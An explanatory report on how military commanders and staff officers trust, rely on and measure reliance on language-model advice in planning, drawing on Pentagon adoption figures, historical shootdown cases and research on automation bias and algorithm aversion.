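# How Commanders and Staff Officers Trust and Use Advice from Language Models

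## How military staffs plan and where language models now help

Large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems that produce text in response to text. Military headquarters now use them to summarise reports, analyse missions, draft orders and propose plans, and since December 2025 the US Department of Defense has been making them available to its whole workforce of about 3 million people. Officers who read the output have to decide how much of it to believe. Psychologists have studied similar decisions about older machines, such as autopilots and alarms, for decades, but few controlled experiments so far have involved both a language model and military participants.

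### The commander, the staff and a river crossing

A commander is the officer who has legal authority over a unit and answers for what it does. In units larger than a company (one or two hundred soldiers), the work is too much for one person, so the commander has a staff of officers who each look after a field such as intelligence, operations or logistics. They gather information, work out options and write orders. The staff's role is to advise, and its instructions are binding only because they carry the commander's authority.

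Suppose a division orders one of its brigades, about 4,000 soldiers under a colonel, to seize a river crossing within 48 hours so that the rest of the division can pass. The river has one road bridge and, six kilometres upstream, a ford that may not bear armoured vehicles after rain. An enemy force of uncertain size holds the far bank. The colonel has to choose where and when to cross, and the staff has to turn that choice into instructions that thousands of people can follow. An old Army rule of thumb is that a headquarters uses no more than a third of the available time for its own planning and leaves the rest to its subordinate units, which gives this staff about 16 hours.

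### The seven steps

US Army brigade staffs turn the division's order into the brigade's own order using the military decision-making process, which the Army's planning manual, FM 5-0, divides into seven steps.

During receipt of mission, the staff mostly reads. The division's order and its annexes can run to many pages. Each staff section starts its running estimate, an assessment of its own field that it keeps up to date (such as how much fuel the brigade has), and the headquarters sends its units a short warning order so that they can start to move. A language model can summarise the division's order, pull out every passage about the bridge and draft the warning order within minutes.

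The staff next carries out mission analysis, in which it works out what the division wants the brigade to do. Some tasks are in the order, but the staff has to infer others, such as finding out whether a ford will bear a tank when much of the plan may depend on it. The officers list the facts and the assumptions they must make where facts are missing. They study the ground and the enemy, and write a short mission statement for the colonel to approve. A model can make the lists, propose inferred tasks and draft the estimates. If its list leaves out the ford, the staff may never send anyone to look.

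In course of action development, the staff invents possible ways to carry out the mission. The brigade could rush the bridge at night, send its main force over the ford and take the bridge from behind, or feign an attack while engineers float a pontoon bridge downstream. Planners check whether the brigade can carry out each option with what it has, whether the likely losses are acceptable, and whether the option differs from the others in more than detail. A model can return five such options, each with a task list, in less time than the staff needs to agree on one.

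In the fourth step, course of action analysis, the staff war-games each option move by move. The brigade acts, an officer playing the enemy responds, and the brigade counters. A model can supply the enemy's moves and keep the record. In the next step, course of action comparison, the staff scores the options on criteria such as speed, expected losses and simplicity, often in a table that gives each criterion a weight. A model can fill in the whole table. Its weights deserve some suspicion, though, because deciding how many casualties an hour is worth is a value judgment, and readers can't tell from the table whether officers debated it.

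During course of action approval, the colonel hears the staff's recommendation and accepts it, changes it or sends the staff back to work. A model can prepare the briefing but has no authority over the choice. In the last step, the staff writes and sends the full order, which has five standard paragraphs (situation, mission, execution, sustainment, command and signal) and annexes. The fixed format suits a language model well. A model can also compare the annexes and flag inconsistencies, such as the artillery and the engineers having different times for the crossing.

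Much staff work happens away from the battlefield. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) draws on his own service as an action officer, one of the staff who handle daily business in the Pentagon and other agencies. He divides the job into a requirement, its assignment, analysis, a deliverable (typically a paper, a course of action or a decision briefing) and follow-through. He thinks agencies can automate much of this work but have hardly begun, and that Pentagon action officers do essentially what their predecessors did in 1956.

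### What staffs use in late 2026

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's portal through which service members, civilian employees and contractors reach commercial language models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the department added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. All three are cleared for sensitive unclassified material but nothing higher, so a brigade's staff could not paste in a secret order from division. Officials plan to put the strongest models on the secret and top-secret networks.

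James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, told a conference on 22 September that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day". He said that roughly 80,000 people in the department used any generative AI when the second Trump administration took office (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). The 1.7 million may already have been out of date. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, gave nearly the same figure at the start of July, and two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported the higher figure, citing a senior official. None of these totals separates officers planning operations from staff doing routine paperwork. Some of the use does reach fighting units, since the GenAI.mil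 task force has been reworking procedures for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, according to Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*.

Opinions inside the Defense Department vary widely. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, spoke to one official who had told subordinates that if they brought a product they had not run through AI at least once, "you don't get to come into my office". Another could do in 20 minutes at home, with a private Claude subscription, what took four hours on government systems.

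Palantir's Maven Smart System is used closer to operations. It combines drone video, satellite images, troop records and supply data in one picture for commanders, and it speeds up targeting. Officials quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, also quoted there, credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, about 340 a day. The Marine Corps told commands at every echelon to give authorised personnel their own accounts from 1 October, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026).

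Maven also gives its users language models, and those have changed. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report in Spanish, says the Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to analyse intelligence. Anthropic wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes", declared the company a supply chain risk and moved to other models, and the two sides went to court. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that Maven had switched months earlier and that its users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. He was defending the switch, so this is weak evidence about users. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that by October Sankar, Palantir's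 technology chief, was listing models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron. He added that people who build applications on the system pick their own models. Whatever staff officers had learned about where Claude tends to go wrong therefore lost much of its use within a few months.

Most of the public detail is about the United States. NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, and officials said it includes language models and is meant partly for planning.

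### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

All of these are decision-support systems, meaning software that offers information or recommendations a person may accept or reject. Trust is that person's attitude towards the adviser, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is whether, and how much, the advice changes the person's decision. The numbers of accounts and users measure neither. Trust and reliance can differ. Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, recalls in Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026) how Major General Hank Taylor, the top US Army officer in Korea, told a convention that "Chat and I are really close lately". That remark is about trust. An officer with an hour left before a briefing may think poorly of the model but still rely on it by handing in its draft.

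Calibrated reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Automation bias is relying too much on a machine, and it takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a staff routes tanks over a bridge that cannot carry them because the model's draft did so. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt, as when a staff never scouts a ford because no list mentioned it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which a person rejects a machine's advice even though it is right or more reliable than the alternative. Canter warns that staffs may distrust valid output or give in to automation bias under high stress.

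A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Burke gives the example of two New York lawyers whom a judge sanctioned in 2023 after they cited court cases that ChatGPT had made up. For the brigade, a model might give a load limit for the bridge that appears in no engineer's survey.

### Labelling a target and writing a plan

Maven gives officers two kinds of advice, which they can check in very different ways. One comes from object detection, software that labels a shape in drone video or a satellite image as, say, a tank. An analyst can check the label by looking at the image, a second sensor may settle the matter if the image is poor, and someone can later count how many labels were correct. But an image of a building shows the roof and not the people under it, and a tired analyst may not look carefully. Still, the object either is a tank or isn't, and someone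 can often find out before anyone fires.

The plan for the river can't be checked against a known answer. Suppose the model recommends the ford, the colonel agrees, and the brigade crosses with forty casualties. Using the bridge might have caused ten casualties or four hundred, but nobody will find out, because the brigade crosses only once. A failed crossing wouldn't prove the advice was bad either, since a sound plan can fail through bad luck.

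Denzel (2026), a Marine Corps planner at U.S. Forces Japan, makes this argument from experience in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*. He holds that the most important judgements in a campaign "cannot be proven correct in advance", because they depend on which objective matters more and which risk to accept, and more data does not settle those questions. He and his colleagues used Claude Sonnet, through Maven on classified networks, to look for ways to define their command's roles and missions. Every framing it produced was orderly and defensible, but each broke down somewhere, usually by subordinating one of the command's roles to another. The planners eventually advised the commander to keep three separate roles and accept the inconsistency. This is one planner's account of his own headquarters. The argument probably applies less to the brigade, because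 its task at the river has a deadline and a clearer definition of success than a campaign does.

The word "targeting" can hide the difference between identifying targets and planning strikes on them. Deciding which aircraft hits which target, and in what order, is planning, and an analyst cannot check it by opening a picture. Sankar told CBS that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it with AI in four hours. Assuming ordinary working weeks, that is about a thousandth of the labour. Sankar works for the company that sells the software, and his comparison is about speed, not the quality of the plans.

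Some parts of a plan have right answers, such as the distance to the ford, the fuel the brigade needs and the bridge's load limit, and a model can get these wrong on an otherwise sensible page. Calibrated reliance has a clear meaning for such questions, as it does for the tank in the image. Its meaning is much less clear for the choice between the ford and the bridge, which is a matter of judgement. The most anyone can ask is that the decision was reasonable given what the staff knew that night.

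## Four views of what goes wrong when officers take advice from a language model

Many lawyers fear that officers will approve whatever an AI system proposes. A smaller group of researchers thinks officers are at least as likely to reject good advice. Others say the procedures, training and screens around an officer matter more than the officer's own beliefs. Several writers on command expect harm even where staffs use the advice well, because people who stop making plans may stop understanding them. Most of the published argument concerns software that nominates targets, and much, but not all, of it also applies to a language model that drafts orders.

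### Approval becomes a formality

People usually defend decision-support systems on the grounds that a human still decides. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, writes that this reassures people because errors in the software don't seem critical if someone will presumably catch them. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, counter that software that finds, selects and nominates targets can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement while a person still signs off. Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. She writes that refusing to supply fully autonomous weapons may be ethically valuable, but seems to suggest that a human's authorisation is the central safeguard.

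*The ‘Need’ for Speed* (Bo and Dorsey, 2024) argues that human reviewers may not catch a system's errors. It cites reports by +972 Magazine that the Israeli military used to generate about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a system called Gospel could produce more than 100 a day. Fifty a year leaves about a week for each target, while at 100 a day one reviewer on a twelve-hour shift has about seven minutes. The paper also cites a reported accuracy of 90% for the Israeli systems. If that rate held, reviewers would have to find ten bad targets in every hundred, every day. The paper argues that people under stress and short of time tend to defer to the machine, and that people in general prefer acting to holding back. It concludes that human judgement may become "de facto, meaningless".

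Some of the reporting behind this is in doubt. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think early accounts were probably wrong to say that operators of Lavender, another Israeli system, had only seconds for each target. They think the number of mistakes depended on how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. The arithmetic still works without the seconds, but the mistakes would then reflect a choice by commanders as much as a weakness of reviewers.

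Deference can also hide where a judgement came from. Bode and Bhila (2024), in *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, argue that people may accept a decision from a machine that they would question from a colleague, because they see the machine as more reliable. The output may then become data for later decisions. In the brigade at the river, staff could copy a guessed load limit for the ford from the model's draft into the engineers' annex, and then into the logistics annex, where it would look like an engineer's figure.

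Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, treat deference as a habit that a commander acquires over many decisions, which they call "habituated compliance". Two of their other concerns seem to apply especially well to language models. If many headquarters use the same few models, they will tend to miss the same surprises. Choices that are really political or ethical can also end up inside the system, where the commander doesn't see that anyone made them. A small example is the choice of weights in a table that compares courses of action.

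This can happen without anyone behaving badly. The model writes five options, scores them and drafts the briefing, the staff tidies the slides, and the colonel approves an option fifteen hours into a shift. The colonel has legally made the decision, but would have needed someone to point out a sixth option or a wrong number in order to refuse, and everyone who might have done so was working from the model's list. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets before an attack cannot legally use the lack of time as an excuse.

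### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence missile system. John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked with it in the late 1970s, writes in a paper for the think tank CNAS (2017) that it has automatic and semi-automatic modes and was among the first US tactical systems able to use lethal force with little direct human oversight. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. They hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White on 2 April (The Register, 2004).

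The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile. The operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained the operators to trust the software. That design made sense for a heavy missile attack, but nearly everything in the sky during the 30-day campaign was friendly. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, all of them successfully or probably so.

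The operators also had few ways to check a label. The electronic system meant to tell friend from foe "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and links to other radars were so weak that a battery could be left largely on its own. The Register quotes a British minister's report on the Tornado that described the US troops as inexperienced and "heavily reliant on technology to make decisions".

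This is good evidence that people will act on a wrong label when their training, the design of the system and the lack of other information all lead them to do so. It is weaker evidence about what the operators believed, because the board's summary contains no testimony from them and its members thought the data were often insufficient to determine exact causes. It also does not show that people naturally defer to machines, since the Army had taught these operators to do so. The comparison with a draft order is loose, because a planning staff has hours to work and can call an engineer.

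### Officers throw away good advice

Yahli Shereshevsky, who teaches law at the University of Haifa, thinks the fear that officers will rubber-stamp a machine's advice has become conventional wisdom without much evidence. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), he writes that legal and ethical scholars often assume people will defer and overlook algorithm aversion, which often appears when the stakes are high, as they are when officers choose whom to strike. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) likewise summarises the research on aversion as finding that people grow more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rise. An experiment that Shereshevsky ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross found no automation bias, though he calls it a single study with clear limits.

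Rejecting good advice can also kill people. Suppose a model correctly warns a brigade that a ford will not bear tanks after rain, but the staff ignores the warning because the same model invented a reference last week. The tanks then get stuck under fire. Probably nobody would record the losses as an AI accident, and perhaps nobody would even remember the warning. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, and think this helps explain why automation bias gets more attention than the rejection of good advice. A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, asks states to train personnel to reduce the risk of automation bias.

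Frank Hoffman, a defence scholar, cites a retired general's view that the risks of AI must be weighed against the clear record of human bias in military history. *AI and Critical Thinking* (Hoffman, 2026) describes headquarters in which everyone has a similar career and education and defers to rank. A good language model might check groupthink there and help officers notice assumptions that no longer hold. A staff that dismisses the model loses this check, and the officers who would benefit most may be the quickest to dismiss it.

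Shereshevsky expects high stakes to make officers wary of the machine, while Bo and Dorsey expect haste and overload to make them lean on it. High stakes and short time often come together in war, as they do for a colonel with an hour left before a crossing. Neither side shows which effect is stronger, so the disagreement is hard to settle by reasoning alone.

### What happened on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the AEGIS radar and weapons system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use the case to show the harm that rejecting a system's advice can do. In their account, AEGIS correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew overrode it. An article published by the Stanley Center says the opposite, that AEGIS wrongly identified the airliner as a fighter and the crew trusted it too much.

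The official inquiry supports neither account. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the findings in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). He wrote that AEGIS had collected accurate data, but that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify an aircraft's type, which was a job for people.

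The crew was tracking a plane on radar coming from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters shared with airliners. The plane's transponder was answering in Mode III, a code that both civilian and military aircraft use. One operator also detected a reply in Mode II, a military code that the airliner was not sending, and announced an F-14 fighter. Crowe thought the equipment might have picked up another aircraft, because the operator had left it set to the range of the airfield. According to Snopes, no console on the ship showed Mode II, contrary to what the crew remembered. One officer suggested that the plane might be commercial, but nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 label.

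Then the officer relaying the plane's altitude reported that it was descending, as an attacker might, although it was climbing. Captain Will Rogers, who was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, had less than five minutes in all to decide whether to fire. Within 20 to 30 seconds of that report, he decided to fire.

So AEGIS gave the crew no correct advice to reject and no wrong advice to follow. People misread accurate data, and almost no one challenged a colleague's wrong label. The case supports the narrower claim that a crew under stress can hold on to a belief that the data in front of it contradict. Crowe judged that the altitude error probably did not decide the outcome, since the captain would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft as hostile anyway. But Crowe was not a detached judge, because he had given the public the first account, in which the plane was diving outside its air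 corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that investigators found it was climbing inside the corridor.

### The procedure decides before the officer does

Kahn and colleagues concede that danger would remain even if no operator were biased. Senior officers might instruct personnel, through a standing procedure, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The results could be just as bad as those of operator bias, since even an officer with excellent judgement would have to follow the order.

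The Patriot case fits this account at least as well as it fits the fear that operators defer to machines. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command said the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in perceived self-defence "in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement". The Defense Science Board recommended a protocol that gives operators more oversight and control, along with changes to software, displays and training. After the Vincennes, Crowe wanted the crew's large display to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Both remedies change the conditions operators work under and don't depend on improving their attitude to machines.

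*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's CSET, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's AEGIS. It concludes that organisations can use the same technology differently, and that their choices of protocol, doctrine, training and certification can build in automation bias. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, traces both shootdown cases to earlier decisions about how the services acquired and developed their systems. It also covers the USS John McCain's 2017 collision with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

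A staff with a language model faces corresponding, routine choices about whether planners write down their own options before they see the model's, who checks the figures, and how long the commander gets with the result. The Pentagon official who would not see anyone whose product had not been through AI at least once had made a rule of this kind, whatever he or she thought about trust. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that the obvious fix, putting a human in front of a machine, does not by itself reduce the risk and can add to the mental load on people who are already under stress.

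Shereshevsky has another worry, developed with Yuval Shany, that also has little to do with trust. He calls it theoretical. The law of war permits attacks on many targets that armies leave alone, sometimes because they cannot find or strike them all. If software found 50 lawful targets a day where people used to find 100 a year, destruction could rise enormously even if officers judged every target correctly.

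The weakness of the procedural view is that it relies on people to follow the procedures. A rule that a second officer must check every figure does not help if that officer is tired and signs without looking, and Bo and Dorsey predict that officers will do this. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing procedures with teams in a laboratory, which would show how well a good rule works when people are tired.

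### Staffs lose the plan and the skill to make one

Even if a headquarters' officers took good advice, rejected bad advice and worked under sensible rules, Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf would still be worried. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) starts from a distinction in US Army doctrine. The science of control is the systems and procedures that help a commander understand and direct a force. The art of command is the "creative and skillful exercise of authority", which rests on experience, intuition and knowledge of one's own soldiers. Wilcox and Metcalf think AI can help with control, but that an Army that concentrates on perfecting control may let the art of command decline.

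They think much of this art lies in ownership. Good staff officers treat the commander's problem as their own, because a person will brief the plan and live with its consequences. Planners should therefore, on this view, stop using the model whenever it begins to weaken their grasp of the plan, and work without it until they understand the problem again. This could matter to the brigade if the river rose overnight with the enemy on the far bank. A staff that had argued for three hours about the pontoon bridge would know why it rejected that option and whether the reason still applied, while a staff that had approved the model's comparison table would have to work this out from the beginning.

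Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, make this point with Eisenhower's remark that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". If people benefit from planning, taking them out of it loses some of that benefit, however sound the resulting plan. Hoffman worries that students who rely heavily on generative AI may become officers with "flabby thinking", less able to challenge what a model gives them. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat connect this concern to their fear of deference. They argue that commanders develop an eye for the decisive point, which Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, by repeatedly making independent judgements, and that deferring to a model deprives them of that practice.

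The Patriot offers a partial parallel. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that, according to an Army briefing, tactical control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air "have atrophied". The Army attributed this to narrow training, so it is evidence that unused skills fade, not that automation made them fade.

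One objection to Wilcox and Metcalf is that commanders have always owned plans they did not write. Before language models, the colonel at the river would not have drafted the artillery annex either, but would have had a staff that could answer questions about it. The disagreement depends on whether officers learn as much by reviewing and correcting a model's plan as by making one themselves. Wilcox and Metcalf describe their own evidence, from war games, as "anecdotal and experiential". They also argue that language models cannot reason about events without precedent, but they base this on exercises in July 2025 with a system built on GPT-4o, and models have improved a great deal since. Their argument about ownership does not depend on that claim, because a better model would, if anything, give a staff less reason to think the problem through on their own.

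None of these writers wants the Army to avoid language models. Hoffman expects well-prepared officers with AI to do better than those without it. Wilcox and Pfaff recall that armies at first limited tanks to the walking pace of infantry, and warn against wasting language models in the same way.

### Where the views fit together and where they part

These views are mostly compatible. A staff can over-trust one kind of advice and under-trust another in the same evening. The brigade might copy the model's load limit for the bridge because it is in a neat table, and dismiss its correct warning about enemy reinforcements because the colonel already favours the bridge. Bo and Dorsey's complaint about speed and volume is largely about how an organisation sets up the work, so their view is close to that of people who put procedures first.

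The remedies are harder to combine. Warnings and extra checks should reduce deference, but they may teach officers to dismiss good advice. Officers who learn to quickly accept sound drafts wrongly reject advice less often, but they get less practice in planning. Which remedy a headquarters needs most depends on ten questions, and the four groups would answer most of them differently.

1. What would count as too much trust in a plan, when nobody can know the right answer? Those who fear deference and those who fear rejection both need a measure, and a questionnaire about attitudes may not supply one.
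2. Do officers in fact follow bad advice more often than they reject good advice?
3. Does the first course of action that a model offers fix the planners' thinking, even when they feel free to change it? If so, careful review at the end comes too late, and the order of work matters more than anyone's scepticism.
4. Do fluent prose, stated confidence and explanations raise trust when the content is no better?
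5. After a model makes something up, do officers check it more carefully, drop it altogether or carry on as before? Shereshevsky's side has most reason to fear that they drop it.
6. Does time pressure push staffs towards the machine, as Bo and Dorsey expect, or back to their own habits?
7. Can training teach officers when to rely on a model? Someone who blames procedures would expect little from training that leaves the procedures alone.
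8. Do staff officers who work with a model lose the ability to plan without one, and do junior officers ever acquire it?
9. What happens to dissent? Hoffman hopes that a model can say what a major won't say to a general. Bode and Bhila's argument suggests that the major will find it harder to object once the machine has agreed with the general.
10. Who answers for the decision? If approval has become a formality, the commander who signs may carry the blame for a choice that others shaped, including the people who bought the software and wrote the procedure.

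## How trust and reliance are measured

Whether officers appear to trust a language model too much depends partly on how researchers measure trust. A captain might rate the model highly on a questionnaire, ignore half of its correct advice in a test, and still appear to rely on it too much if the same answers are scored differently. Researchers mostly use three methods, none designed for a staff writing a plan: questionnaires, experiments in which people rate imaginary systems, and tasks in which people answer a question, see advice and answer again.

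### Questionnaires

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published one of the most widely used trust questionnaires. It has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Some concern confidence and reliability, and others concern suspicion and deception. Researchers often insert the name of their own system into the statements. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, replaced "automation" with "Automatic Target Cuing System".

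Jian and colleagues' 2000 paper never defines trust. According to *Trust in Automation* (2025) in the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires about people and robots, the paper's scale meets only 46% of the criteria for a well-built scale. It treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of one line, so an officer who likes the model's summaries but distrusts its numbers would score near the middle, as would one who has hardly used it. In 2024 the US Army Research Laboratory re-analysed trust data, splitting the statements into two factors instead.

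Körber's 2019 scale defines trust as a user's willingness to be vulnerable to an automated system's actions, in the expectation that it will do something important, whether or not the user can monitor it. This definition fits a colonel who signs an order without time to check the annexes. But according to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), which gives the scale 62%, the scale's final statements do not capture the definition.

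The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, built the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). Four of its nine statements concern how well a user understands the system, and five concern how well the system performs. This distinction suits language models because an officer may see good output every day and still have little idea when the model fails.

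Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, tested whether TOAST scores predict what people do. The 294 participants, who were recruited online and were not soldiers, sorted pictures of live cartridges from empty casings. They had help from software, not a language model, that was right either 90% or 60% of the time. Late in the experiment, participants chose whether to use it for four pictures at a time, while the penalty for a mistake varied. The share who did the work by hand varied closely with the penalty, but people's reliance on the software did not correlate with their TOAST scores. Porter and Fealing note that people also hand work to a machine because they are bored or because the task is too strenuous to do alone, which may be one reason for the lack of correlation.

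Other experiments find only a loose link between what people report and what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, so reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behavior. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 199 online participants to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an older kind of text classifier. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, participants who also saw explanations switched to the advice 39% of the time, compared with 30% for those who did not. Yet the two groups' average trust scores were almost identical, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7.

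The timing of a questionnaire also affects what it measures. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) explain that people start with a general disposition to trust or distrust, which influences them less as they gain experience with a particular system. A survey on the day a headquarters receives its language model accounts would therefore mostly measure that disposition.

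Dropping questionnaires would not solve the problem. According to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, the same decision to rely on a system can come from quite different attitudes. An officer who hands in a draft because they trust it and one who does so because they are rushed would probably behave differently if they had more time to check it.

### Rating imaginary systems

In a conjoint experiment, people judge a series of invented systems whose features vary at random. The researcher can then estimate how much each feature changes people's judgements, averaged across variations in the other features.

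Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used this method in October 2023 with senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army was using in a large war. The descriptions varied in nine respects, including purpose, precision, degree of autonomy, civilian deaths and regulation. Officers rated their trust after each one on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.31 lower when the risk to civilians was greatest than when it was least, and 0.11 higher at the greatest precision than at the lowest. This is more informative than asking officers directly whether casualties matter to them, since nearly all would say yes.

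The method is much weaker at predicting what officers would do. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology, but the officers only rated descriptions. They received no correct or incorrect advice, so their ratings cannot show whether they trust too much. The technology described was not a language model. Combining features at random produced some odd cases, such as a communications relay that causes civilian casualties. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the lost sleep and anxiety of a crisis.

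### Answering twice

Advice-taking tasks come closer to behaviour. A person answers a question, sees the advice, and answers again. When the answer is a number, the usual measure is

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose an engineer estimates that a brigade needs 10 hours to cross a river, the model estimates 16, and the engineer settles on 12. The weight of advice is the 2-hour shift divided by the 6-hour gap between the first estimate and the advice, or about 0.33. A weight of 0 means the engineer kept the first estimate, and 1 means the engineer adopted the model's. The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. It also doesn't account for the accuracy of the advice. The engineer relied on the model too much if the crossing takes 9 hours, and too little if it takes 15.

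For questions with a right answer, researchers can compare reliance with the truth:

over-reliance = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice

under-reliance = right advice rejected / all right advice

Schemmer and colleagues saw a flaw in measures of this kind. If an officer's answer matches the advice, the officer may have been persuaded or may have thought the same from the start. They therefore count only the questions on which the first answer and the advice differ, and where one of them is right:

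relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected by following right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

Both run from 0 to 1, and perfect judgement would score 1 on each. Since nobody achieves that, Schemmer and colleagues set a more practical standard for appropriate reliance, their term for calibrated reliance. Under this standard, the person with advice must do better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

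These measures need a first answer from each participant, but asking for one changes the task. An officer who must answer first has thought about the problem before seeing the advice, whereas in a headquarters the model's draft may well arrive before anyone has thought about it. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 asked for a first answer, and 20 used lay people rather than specialists. The stakes were also often low; Schemmer and colleagues, for example, paid 12 cents for each correct answer.

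These tasks also tend to miss errors of omission, in which a person overlooks something because the system did not flag it. Participants who receive advice on every question have no chance to make this error. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their experiment with West Point cadets.

### One officer and a hundred disagreements

Suppose an officer answers a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a road will carry a tank, and then receives advice that contradicts the first answer 100 times. If the advice is right in 60 of those cases, the officer's first answer was wrong in those 60 and right in the other 40, because there are only two possible answers.

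| | Officer follows the advice | Officer keeps the first answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Advice wrong | 10 | 30 | 40 |

Suppose an officer receives 100 recommendations, 40 of them wrong, and follows 10 of the wrong ones and rejects 30 of the 60 correct ones. Over-reliance is 10 out of 40, or 25%, and under-reliance is 30 out of 60, or 50%. Some researchers divide by all the trials instead, as Kahn and colleagues did in their main comparison of cadets with the public. This gives the same officer 10% over-reliance and 30% under-reliance. These figures are also valid, but they depend on how often the advice was wrong, which the experimenter chose. If only 5 of the 100 recommendations had been wrong and the officer had followed all 5, the first method would give 100% over-reliance and the second 5%.

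The officer ends with 60 correct answers, 30 from following right advice and 30 from rejecting wrong advice. That is 20 more than the officer got alone, but no better than following the advice every time. By the standard of Schemmer and colleagues, the officer has not relied on the advice appropriately, even though relative self-reliance is fairly high at 0.75 (relative AI reliance is 0.5). *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues that researchers too often treat reliance and decision quality as the same thing.

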